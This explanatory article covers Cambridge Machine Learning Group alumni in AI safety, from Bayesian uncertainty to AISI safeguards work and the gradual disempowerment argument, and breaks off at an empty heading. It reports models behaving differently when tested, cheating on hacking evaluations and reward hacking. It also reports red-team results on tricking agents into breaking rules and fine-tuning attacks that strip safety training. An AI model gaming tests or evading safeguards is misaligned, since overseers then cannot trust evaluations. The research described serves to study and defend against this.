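# Alumni of the Cambridge Machine Learning Group in AI safety research and government

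## The Cambridge group, its probabilistic methods and where its members went

The Cambridge Machine Learning Group is part of the Department of Engineering at the University of Cambridge. It specialises in probabilistic, or Bayesian, machine learning, which involves building systems that learn from data and attach a degree of confidence to their predictions. More than a hundred people have worked or studied there and moved on, most of them to technology companies and universities. A few now work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Yarin Gal is research director of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the British government. David Duvenaud led a team that designed safety evaluations at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. David Krueger ran a safety lab within the Cambridge group.

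Spending years on the mathematics of uncertainty might affect how people think about dangerous AI, for instance by making them distrust a test that finds no problems. Judging whether it does requires some knowledge of what the group taught.

### The group and its lab

Zoubin Ghahramani led the group for much of its history. He took a doctorate at MIT in 1995, worked in Toronto with the neural network pioneer Geoff Hinton, helped to found the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London and moved to Cambridge in 2006, according to his staff page, *Zoubin Ghahramani*. According to old news items from the Cambridge Machine Learning Group, he had three new doctoral students in September 2006 and was about to teach a new machine learning course, 4F13. Carl Rasmussen joined as a lecturer in March 2007. The course was later renamed Probabilistic Machine Learning, and the group's home page, *Latest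 News*, lists both men as its teachers. They also ran a weekly reading group, and the University of Cambridge's *Machine Learning Reading Group @ CUED* has an archive of 433 talks.

The group belongs to the Computational and Biological Learning Lab, which Rasmussen heads and which studies brains as well as machines. The lab's neuroscientists use robots and virtual reality to investigate how people learn. The rationale, according to the University of Cambridge's *Computational and Biological Learning Laboratory*, is that animals still adapt better than computers do and that engineers can borrow from them. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *About Us* page mentions applications in neuroscience, bioinformatics, finance, social networks and physics, but not AI safety.

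Ghahramani had some connection with AI safety. An older University of Cambridge profile, *Professor Zoubin Ghahramani FRS*, lists him as a deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the consequences of AI for society. He then went into industry, first as chief scientist at Uber and later as a vice president at Google DeepMind, but kept his Cambridge chair, according to MIT Technology Review's *Zoubin Ghahramani*. The later faculty include José Miguel Hernández Lobato, a full professor since 2025 according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), and Richard Turner, whose home page, *Rich Turner*, lists him as the Cambridge lead of a national research hub for probabilistic AI. Krueger was their colleague for some years and the only one of them whose lab's purpose was AI safety.

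### What the group taught

In the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly someone should believe something, given what they have seen. *Bayesian Methods for Machine Learning* (Ghahramani, 2005), a summer-school tutorial, gives two classic arguments that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. The physicist Richard Cox showed that anyone who grades beliefs with numbers and accepts a few modest demands of consistency ends up with those rules. The Dutch book theorem shows that if someone's beliefs break the rules and they will bet at odds that match those beliefs, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

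The rule for changing one's mind is Bayes' rule. Write θ for the unknown quantity and D for the data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

Here p(θ) is the prior, the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D), which only makes the resulting probabilities sum to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

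A Bayesian then predicts by averaging the predictions of every hypothesis, weighted by posterior probability, rather than using only the best hypothesis. This matters a lot when data is scarce but hardly at all when it is plentiful, because the posterior then concentrates in one place. A neural network's θ consists of millions or billions of numbers, so nobody can compute the average exactly, and much of the group's research went into approximating it. One method on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Deep Learning* publications page treats the right depth for a network as unknown and averages the predictions from several depths in a single pass through the network.

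Such a prediction involves two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world and remains however much data is collected. Someone handed an unfamiliar coin does not know how biased it is, which is epistemic uncertainty. After ten thousand tosses they know the bias very well but still cannot predict the next toss, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Modelling*, Ghahramani (2010) asked for tools that represent both, describing them instead as uncertainty about a model's structure and parameters, and noise in the data.

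Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out to be true. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration is a fairly weak virtue by itself, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. People check calibration on past cases.

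The group's signature tool was the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Rasmussen's 2006 textbook on it, written with Chris Williams, is free on his home page, *Carl Edward Rasmussen*. *A Tutorial on Gaussian Processes (or why I don't use SVMs)* (Ghahramani, 2011) introduces it through the simple task of learning an unknown curve, with error bars, from scattered points. Before seeing any points, one assumes that the curve's heights at any set of inputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, and chooses a formula, the kernel, for how strongly the heights at two inputs correlate. Usually the heights at neighbouring inputs correlate strongly and those at distant inputs barely at all. Bayes' rule then updates this prior with the measured points. Suppose the prior gives every height a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and someone measures a height y at one input, without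 noise. At another input whose height has correlation ρ with the measured one, the posterior mean is ρy and the posterior variance is 1 − ρ². The variance falls to 0.19 at a nearby input with ρ = 0.9 but stays at 1 at a distant input with ρ = 0. The error bars are therefore tight near the data and wide elsewhere, provided the kernel is sensible.

### Twenty clean prompts

This bears directly on testing AI models. Suppose a company writes 20 prompts designed to elicit a forbidden behaviour from a new model, and the model passes every one. Nobody should conclude from those 20 passes that its failure rate in use will be zero.

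If θ is the failure rate and the prompts are independent draws, the probability of 20 passes in a row is (1 − θ)^20. Multiplying this by a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, and rescaling so that the total is one gives the posterior 21(1 − θ)^20, the Beta(1, 21) distribution. Its mean is 1/22, or about 4.5%, which is also the probability that the next prompt produces a failure, because that probability is the average of θ over the posterior. The probability that the true rate exceeds some value t is (1 − t)^21, which falls to 5% when t is about 13%. The tester can therefore be 95% sure that the failure rate is below about 13%, which is not very reassuring. A model that fails one prompt in twenty would still pass all 20 prompts 36% of the time.

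After 200 clean prompts the posterior is Beta(1, 201). The mean drops to 0.5% and the 95% bound to about 1.5%.

| Clean prompts | Posterior | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Beta(1, 21) | 4.5% | about 13% |
| 200 | Beta(1, 201) | 0.5% | about 1.5% |

The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so it takes many to test for rare disasters. To be 95% sure that a model fails less than once in a million prompts, a tester who starts from the same prior needs about three million prompts without a failure.

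The flat prior is open to objection, but estimates from reasonable priors tend to converge as the data come in. Ghahramani's 2005 tutorial also covered the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%. With the Jeffreys prior, the mean after 20 clean prompts is 2.4% instead of 4.5%, which is a meaningful difference. After 200, it is 0.25% instead of 0.5%, which few people would argue over.

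The other assumption is that the test prompts come from the same population as the prompts the model will receive in use. When they do not, the difference is called a distribution shift, and more data of the same sort will not correct for it. Suppose the 200 prompts were all short questions in English, and one tenth of real use consists of long tasks in other languages. The test contains no information about that tenth. If the model fails on all of it, the overall failure rate is at least 10%, and the calculated bound of 1.5% is wrong. A careful Bayesian would put a separate flat prior, with a mean of 50%, on the failure rate for the untested tenth, and would expect an overall failure rate of about 5.4%. Another ten thousand short English questions would leave that figure at about 5%. If real use has nothing in common with the test, the bound gives no information about the failure rate in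 use, even though the arithmetic is correct.

A Gaussian process handles this better, up to a point, because its error bars widen for inputs that look unlike the data. But the kernel has to measure the right kind of similarity, which is hard to arrange for AI models. A model may react to signs that it is being tested, so it can behave differently on a test prompt and a nearly identical real request. In January 2026 Anthropic updated Petri, its tool for automated behavioural audits, to make the test scenarios more realistic for this reason. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities, so raw scores on those evaluations may measure something other than skill. AISI has also argued that evaluations of AI agents need to account for the computing power a model gets while it works. An agent tested with little computing power may be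 able to do considerably more for a customer who gives it a lot.

Any statistician, Bayesian or not, would say that a sample has to resemble the population. The Cambridge methods add a habit of writing that assumption down so that others can dispute it.

### Where the former members went

In July 2026 the Cambridge Machine Learning Group listed 109 former members on its website. According to the jobs listed there, 57 work at companies, including 17 at Google DeepMind, and 45 hold academic posts. The other seven have no listed employer or work elsewhere, such as at a health technology office in Singapore. Some of the company jobs are far from AI research, such as the head of data science roles at McLaren Racing and Marks and Spencer.

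Many of the job titles on the list are out of date. It describes Felipe Tobar as a research fellow at the University of Chile, but according to the university he has been an associate professor there since June 2021. The list also mixes former students with postdocs, visitors and faculty, so the people on it did not necessarily train at Cambridge. Knowing someone's employer also tells us little about what they work on. A "Research Scientist at Google DeepMind" might work on safety full-time or not at all.

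With those cautions, six people on the list have a clear connection to AI safety or to AI policy in government. Five of them are easy to place:

- Yarin Gal wrote his doctorate in the group under Ghahramani, as UCSP's *Yarin Gal*, a speaker's page from a Peruvian university, confirms. In May 2026 the institute's own staff page, AISI's *Yarin Gal*, still had him as research director.
- David Duvenaud, another Cambridge PhD, is an associate professor at the University of Toronto and works on keeping states and institutions aligned with human interests, according to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, from a training programme for safety researchers.
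- David Krueger was never a student in the group. He came as an assistant professor, and his page at the Computational and Biological Learning Lab gave reducing the risk of human extinction from AI as a broad interest. He is now at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.
- Nitarshan Rajkumar appears as a member on the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Publications* page and went into AI policy. The list of former members gives no job for him.
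- Adrià Garriga-Alonso is on the list as a research scientist at FAR AI, a non-profit that does safety research.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela is no longer head of preparedness at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, although the list gives him that post. It would have made him the most senior safety official in industry to have come out of the group, but his tie to Cambridge was brief. According to the career history in Stackforce's *Joaquin Quiñonero Candela*, he took his doctorate in Denmark and was a guest lecturer at Cambridge for seven months in 2012, when he and Rasmussen rebuilt the machine learning course. He shared the group's interests, and his early publications in dblp, a computer science bibliography, include edited volumes on Gaussian processes and on evaluating predictive uncertainty. He then spent about a decade at Facebook and LinkedIn, part of it running teams for "responsible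 AI".

OpenAI's preparedness team assesses whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. Quiñonero Candela says he headed it from March 2024 to April 2025, but Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* dates his start to July 2024. SiliconANGLE (2025) supports the later date, since OpenAI moved his predecessor, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Quiñonero Candela also says he led the work on the second version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and releasing powerful models, and chaired the internal group that reviewed models before release.

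He left the post to become an intern on OpenAI's health team, writing code again after eleven years away. OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025) shows that he was head of recruiting by July 2025. Since February 2026 he has been an ordinary member of the technical staff. That month OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its new head of preparedness, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*.

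## Yarin Gal: from model uncertainty to safeguards in the UK government

When Yarin Gal was a doctoral student at Cambridge, neural networks worked well on images and large datasets, where Gaussian processes did badly, but they lacked the error bars that Gaussian processes gave. An image classifier's scores look like probabilities, but it may give a score near 100% to an input unlike anything in its training data. Gal and his supervisor, Zoubin Ghahramani, found a way to get error bars from already trained networks with little extra effort.

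### Monte Carlo dropout

The method reuses dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units for each training example. This makes it harder for the network to memorise its data. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training and scale down the weights to compensate, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

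Their procedure, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times on the same input, switching off a new random set of units each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction. The variance of the outputs, plus a constant for noise in the data, is the uncertainty. Suppose five runs on a familiar input give 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10, and five runs on an unfamiliar one give 2, 18, 9, −5 and 26. The prediction is 10 for both, but the variance between runs is 0.4 for the familiar input and 122 for the unfamiliar one. A single run with dropout off would give only one number for each input, which would not show this difference.

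It is not obvious that this spread has anything to do with a posterior. Nobody can compute a large network's posterior exactly, so the usual approach, variational inference, is to choose a manageable family of distributions and search it for the one closest to the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani chose a family in which each column of a weight matrix takes either a learned value or zero, at random. Drawing a network from such a distribution is the same thing as applying dropout. Finding the closest distribution, q, then means minimising

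−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where ω stands for all the weights, p(ω) for the prior, and X and Y for the training inputs and outputs. The first term measures how badly networks drawn from q fit the data. With one random draw per example, it becomes the ordinary training error under dropout. The second term measures how far q strays from the prior, and it comes out approximately as the penalty on large weights that engineers already use. So anyone who had trained a network with dropout and that penalty had already fitted an approximate posterior without meaning to. The model behind this posterior is a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes in layers.

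Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii, making the networks extrapolate far beyond the data. The predictions were absurd both with dropout off and with Monte Carlo dropout, but only Monte Carlo dropout gave wide error bars indicating that the prediction was uncertain.

The approximation is crude, though, as a network with a single weight shows. Suppose the truth is y = 2x, the data contain no noise, and dropout switches the weight off in one run out of ten. Training settles on a weight of 2, so nine runs in ten predict 2x and the tenth predicts 0. This spread is the same after ten million data points as after ten. A real posterior would have narrowed around 2, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data come in. A large network can spread the computation across many units, which makes the problem milder,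 but the width of the error bars still depends on a dropout rate that somebody chose.

Gal accepted part of this. In their 2017 paper *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall wrote that well-calibrated error bars require a search over dropout rates, which takes too much computation for large models and is impossible for agents that learn by trial and error. Their method adjusts the dropout rate during training, along with the weights, so that the rate can fall as data accumulate. Gal also doubted some comparisons between rival methods. According to the University of Oxford's list of his publications, he and two colleagues exposed a flaw in the usual experiments in 2018 and asked researchers to test every method under identical conditions.

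The other reply is that competing methods doubled the number of parameters, as Gal and Ghahramani pointed out, whereas theirs required no change to the network. That seems a good tradeoff for spotting unusual inputs, where only the ranking matters, but a worse one for someone who needs the probability itself.

### Safety in the thesis and in self-driving cars

The first chapter of Gal's Cambridge thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), has a section on AI safety, which his online post about the thesis lists first among the new material. Gal illustrates the problem with a website that identifies dog breeds and will name a breed even when given a photo of a cat. A cancer detector may likewise return a result for an unfamiliar scan and sway the expert who reads it. If the detector also reported its uncertainty, the expert would know when it was "essentially guessing at random". Gal applied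 the same reasoning to self-driving cars, nuclear plants and high-frequency trading, where a system could pass uncertain cases to a human or to a slower and better model.

Gal knew that most people in the field meant something else by AI safety. He cited work on reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its own learning process, but said he would discuss models whose ordinary mistakes endanger life. The section does not cover deliberate misuse of AI, which later became his main safety topic.

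This is the best direct evidence that Gal's Bayesian training led him to safety. He started with a tool for measuring uncertainty and looked for places where ignorance could kill someone. His slides for *2017 OReilly talk* (2017) list AI safety among the research opportunities that come from connecting deep learning to Bayesian probability, and the same year he helped to write a paper on the safety of cars. This continued work suggests that safety was more to him than a motivation for a thesis, though it was a fashionable one in 2016.

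In *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, McAllister, Gal and colleagues treated a self-driving car as a chain of components: one perceives the scene, the next predicts how other road users will move, and the last decides what to do. They cited the first death involving an assisted driving system, in which the perception component misclassified the white side of a trailer as bright sky and the decision component acted on the error.

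Their main example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the road. Suppose the perception component gives a 30% chance that the car is in the turning lane. If it passes on only its best guess, that the car is going straight, the planner keeps the vehicle moving. If it passes on the 30%, the planner can slow the vehicle down. McAllister and colleagues wanted every component to accept probabilities as input and produce them as output. They proposed this as a research agenda, without a road test, and acknowledged that existing approximations could understate a model's uncertainty and that nobody knew how the errors of several approximations would add up along the chain.

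### Semantic entropy

Gal moved to Oxford, where he leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML). Safety is only part of the group's work, which also includes publications on exoplanets, electron microscopy and the discovery of new materials. Some of its students went into safety too. OATML's *Group Members* page lists Sören Mindermann, a doctoral student there until 2023, who became the second-named author of the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

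Language models made uncertainty harder to measure. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning, so a model can vary its wording a lot while giving the same answer every time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measured the variation in meaning instead. Gal was one of the four authors, all from OATML. Their method has three steps:

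1. Put the same question to the model ten times, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model judges whether they do.
3. Work out the probability p(c) of each group c and compute the entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

In the simplest version, p(c) is the share of the answers that fall in the group. If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the model gives one answer in ten different wordings, they form a single group and the semantic entropy is 0. Counting each wording as a separate answer would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten answers.

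Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model is confabulating if it names one target for a cancer drug on one run and a slightly different target on the next. The researchers tested six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions that included trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. The score in the table is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

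| Method | How it judges an answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across ten answers | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model's own verdict on its answer, after seeing alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Variation in exact wording | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's score of 0.79 is a clear improvement, but the method still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order. It also needs no training examples, which helps because the trained classifier got worse when the test questions came from a different source than its training questions. Some of the remaining errors come from the grouping step. In one case, the method counted a model's answers as disagreeing because some gave an exact launch date and another gave only the year.

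A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy misses errors a model repeats consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had been right ten times. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address models that learned a falsehood in training or that systematically mislead the user. These failures are among those that worry safety researchers most.

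According to the abstract on Gal's OATML page, semantic entropy identified uncertain answers better than perplexity, a standard measure based on word probabilities, in a 2025 test on questions from the British professional examinations in obstetrics and gynaecology. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, another medical article from 2025, recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical work. Such a gate would still let through any mistake that a model had learned consistently from outdated textbooks.

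In other recent work, Gal and colleagues used a related measure, CoT Entropy, on models that check mathematical reasoning one step at a time, and found that it made the checking more reliable. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from 2026, proposes another measure of uncertainty about meaning. Gal has also returned to the problem of error bars that are too narrow. He worked with José Miguel Hernández Lobato of the Cambridge group and others to correct a popular shortcut that applies Bayesian methods only to a network's last layer. The corrected variances are provably at least as large as the old ones.

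### From the Taskforce to AISI

On 7 September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its first progress report that Gal would join as research director and keep his post at Oxford. He was the first to hold the job, according to Christ Church, Oxford's *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce* (2023). The Taskforce was a small team in the UK's science and technology ministry, set up to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI models. It argued that government should do this work because AI companies should not be "marking their own homework".

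The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. A 2024 progress report from AISI lists Gal as one of three research directors, alongside Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield. His current position is less clear. AISI's website still listed him as research director in May 2026, but his OATML page describes him as an expert adviser to the institute and a former research director of the Taskforce, where he founded the Safeguards team. The OATML page is probably more reliable, because it lists a paper for a 2026 conference.

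AISI had about 100 employees and £360 million of government money in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It tests models' ability to help with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and studies how they manipulate people. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their models.

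Safeguards are technical measures meant to stop people from using an AI system to cause harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. The Safeguards team attacks these measures, tells the companies what it finds and works on better ones. Xander Davies, a doctoral student of Gal's at Oxford, leads the institute's red teaming (simulated attacks), according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. The New York Times reported that his team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

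This problem differs from the one in Gal's thesis, where a cat photo reaches a dog website by accident, whereas an attacker keeps looking for an input that works. Gal, Davies and colleagues saw the effect of repeated attempts in a public competition in which people tried 1.8 million times to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. Just over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 tries.

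Gal's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024) describes another way tests mislead. It opens with the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road.

### Deep Ignorance

Safeguards are hardest to maintain on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. The developer cannot monitor their use or take them back, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training) have usually been enough to undo their safety training. Gal and his co-authors have also found limits in the safeguards companies put on their own fine-tuning services.

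In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from AISI, OATML and the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They used a public set of questions about related areas of biology as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge.

They filtered the training data in up to two stages. A language model first extracted a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects, and the filter flagged any training document with at least two of them. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The whole process took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

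The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. The "weak" filter did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it deleted 4.96%. So the classifier cleared nearly half of what the word list had flagged in that stage. Christ Church, Oxford's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025) credits the team with removing "only the relevant materials", which is too generous to the strong filter, since it must also have deleted a good deal of harmless biology.

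The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option questions, so to measure what the filtered models had lost, the team dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and on that version the filtered models did about as well as chance. They showed no loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

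The filtered models also resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text the filter had removed, and their scores on the biology questions stayed low. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier defences withstood. One of those defences, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same text did not undo the filtering.

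O'Brien and colleagues admit that ten thousand steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They hope attackers will find good data harder to get than computing time, since their own stand-in dataset and its questions cost over $200,000 to make, but they do not know how much data a real attacker would need.

Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages beat every defence the team tried. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent bad behaviour, as opposed to dangerous knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts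 found in few documents, and that toxic behaviour doesn't depend on such facts. This explanation is plausible but untested. It is also unclear whether the result would carry over to larger models, because the team's models were weak even for their size.

### Bayesian methods in the safeguards work

*Deep Ignorance* contains almost nothing that a student would have learned only in the Cambridge group. Its error bars show averages and standard deviations over three or four repeated attacks, with no prior or posterior. Its classifier gives each document a probability score and deletes those that score above a threshold, as most spam filters do. The paper comes closest to Gal's older concerns when it cautions that failed attacks do not show a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2024 work by Gal on this point.

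Gal advised on *Deep Ignorance*, as did Irving and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the idea for the paper. O'Brien led the filtering and Stephen Casper led the attacks. The Bayesian research continues separately in Oxford, and Gal is the only *Deep Ignorance* author who is also an author on the recent papers on CoT Entropy and last-layer uncertainty.

Gal has said little about how he moved from model uncertainty to safeguards. In the Christ Church, Oxford article, he called open-weight models "a remaining massive challenge" for safeguards but did not mention uncertainty. His OATML page still describes his early work as tools that can indicate when they are "guessing at random", a phrase from his thesis, and lists his government posts separately. When the Frontier AI Taskforce hired him, it introduced him simply as "a globally recognised leader in Machine Learning", without connecting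 his early work to his new role.

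## David Duvenaud: from Gaussian processes to gradual disempowerment

David Duvenaud has moved further from Bayesian methods than Gal has, and he has said more about why. He wrote his Cambridge doctorate under Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani, according to his home page. Anyone who uses a Gaussian process has to choose a kernel. People usually did this by hand, but Duvenaud wanted a computer to do it.

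He and several colleagues built a program that became the Automatic Statistician. It starts with a few simple kernels, such as those for straight lines, smooth curves and repeating patterns, and combines them by adding and multiplying. Adding the straight-line kernel to the repeating one gives a trend with a cycle on top, while multiplying them gives a cycle whose swings grow over time. At each step the program keeps the combination that fits the data best, after a penalty for complexity, and tries to extend it. Each component has a simple meaning, so the program can describe the finished model in English. Its description of monthly airline passenger numbers included a steady rise and a yearly cycle that grew larger.

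At the University of Toronto, Duvenaud and his students developed neural differential equations, networks that transform their input continuously instead of through a fixed number of layers.

### The move away from technical alignment

Duvenaud worked at Anthropic from June 2023 to October 2024, while on sabbatical from the University of Toronto. According to his CV, he led Alignment Evaluations, a team of five that built tests the company needed under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. The team tested whether models could undermine human oversight.

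Duvenaud began to wonder what would happen if alignment work succeeded and AI systems did what their developers or users intended. In August 2025 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that his interest came partly from a question he had put to people at several AI companies. He asked them, if they built an aligned AGI, an AI system that can do any intellectual work a person can, "how does it end up that it's running the country"? He expected the government to demand a version that never refused its orders.

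Duvenaud wrote on an online forum that over two years he had asked many people at the major labs, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like. He had not heard of any plan from them that went beyond "we'll solve alignment while avoiding an arms race". The nearest thing he found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, which barely addressed power, the state or what people would do. Duvenaud now works mainly on these questions, which his MATS profile calls "civilizational alignment". In explaining his change of focus, he describes a gap he noticed in the companies' plans and does not mention Bayesian statistics.

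### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, tried to describe what could go wrong. Duvenaud is the last of the six authors, and David Krueger is another. They released the paper in January 2025 and published a shorter version at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, that July. Most stories about AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover. This one does not require any AI system to disobey its owner. It runs roughly as follows:

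1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought.
2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, which removes the need for them.
3. Competition punishes those who hold back. A company or country that keeps people in important roles loses ground to one that replaces them.
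4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so people who lose influence over one find it harder to defend their influence over the others.
5. People may end up unable to command resources or affect events, and would then have no means of reversing the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI will strengthen existing bad incentives. Duvenaud's example is clickbait, which the market rewards even though viewers regret watching it and producers know it is poor. Giving every producer an aligned AI assistant would not change that.

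The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions treat people well because they need them. The evidence is indirect, because nobody has seen an economy or a state that could do without people. Duvenaud cites an account by the political scientist Allan Dafoe in which Prussia began educating its population in the 1700s because mass armies with muskets had become more effective than knights and badly armed peasants. The elites disliked educating the population but had to compete. Duvenaud reasons that if military need helped create modern citizenship, losing that need could undo it.

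Oil states offer a closer comparison. Saudi Arabia's government gets most of its wealth from oil and gives its citizens little say in politics. But Duvenaud says Norway, which also has a lot of oil, handled the same situation well because it already had a strong democracy. This counts against any version of the argument in which disempowerment is inevitable. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still needs people to work as nurses, soldiers and civil servants.

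### The economy, culture and the state

Duvenaud expects that, next to AI, adults will look to employers the way 12-year-olds do now. Employers would not want 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour and even if it were legal, because they would need too much supervision. He accepts in principle the argument, common among economists, that there is always more work to do and so people should be able to find jobs at some wage, but hiring someone costs more than the wage. He also expects a hospital that lets a person operate to seem reckless once machines operate more safely than surgeons do.

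People might still live well for a long time, because most goods and services would become cheap. Duvenaud thinks the danger comes later, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. Officials might then ask why one family should occupy an acre that could support millions of digital minds. He compares this to property taxes, which already push some older people out of houses larger than they need.

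The part about culture is the least developed, and Duvenaud credits it to Kulveit. In the past, groups with self-destructive customs tended to die out or adopt their neighbours' ways. His extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he tells it, believed in neither violence nor sex. That pressure is weaker now that societies are rich and share much of their culture. AI systems will also produce more of the culture, some of it for one another. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested and the company backed down. Duvenaud conceded that this was not disempowerment, since the users got what they wanted, but it does show that people will campaign to give resources to an AI system. In a December 2025 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he discussed why aligning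 AI with human interests might itself become unpopular.

A government's budget illustrates the argument about the state most clearly. In an invented example, a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion from taxes on wages and £20 billion from taxes on AI profits. A training scheme that costs £5 billion and raises all wages by a tenth brings in another £8 billion, so it pays for itself. Twenty years later the government raises £300 billion, but only £15 billion comes from taxes on wages. The same scheme at the same cost now brings in £1.5 billion, so the government loses £3.5 billion.

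| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | £80 billion | £15 billion |
| Tax on AI profits | £20 billion | £285 billion |
| Net return on the training scheme | +£3 billion | −£3.5 billion |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of workers strike all year | 8% | 0.5% |

This government could afford the scheme much more easily than before, and voters might insist on it. But the government would no longer have a financial reason to train people, and it could ignore a strike.

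People would also lose other kinds of leverage. Someone who announces a coup today has to persuade soldiers to follow, but an automated army would obey whoever controls the software. Canadian truckers protested against a vaccine rule by parking their trucks in the capital, which they could not have done if the trucks had driven themselves and belonged to someone else. Duvenaud expects people without jobs to spend their time lobbying for a larger share of a universal basic income. Politics might then become so unstable that any government would feel forced to restrict political activity.

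The domains interact. For example, a government could pass laws to protect jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of that money on lobbying and changing public opinion, and each success would bring them more money to spend.

### Measures and remedies

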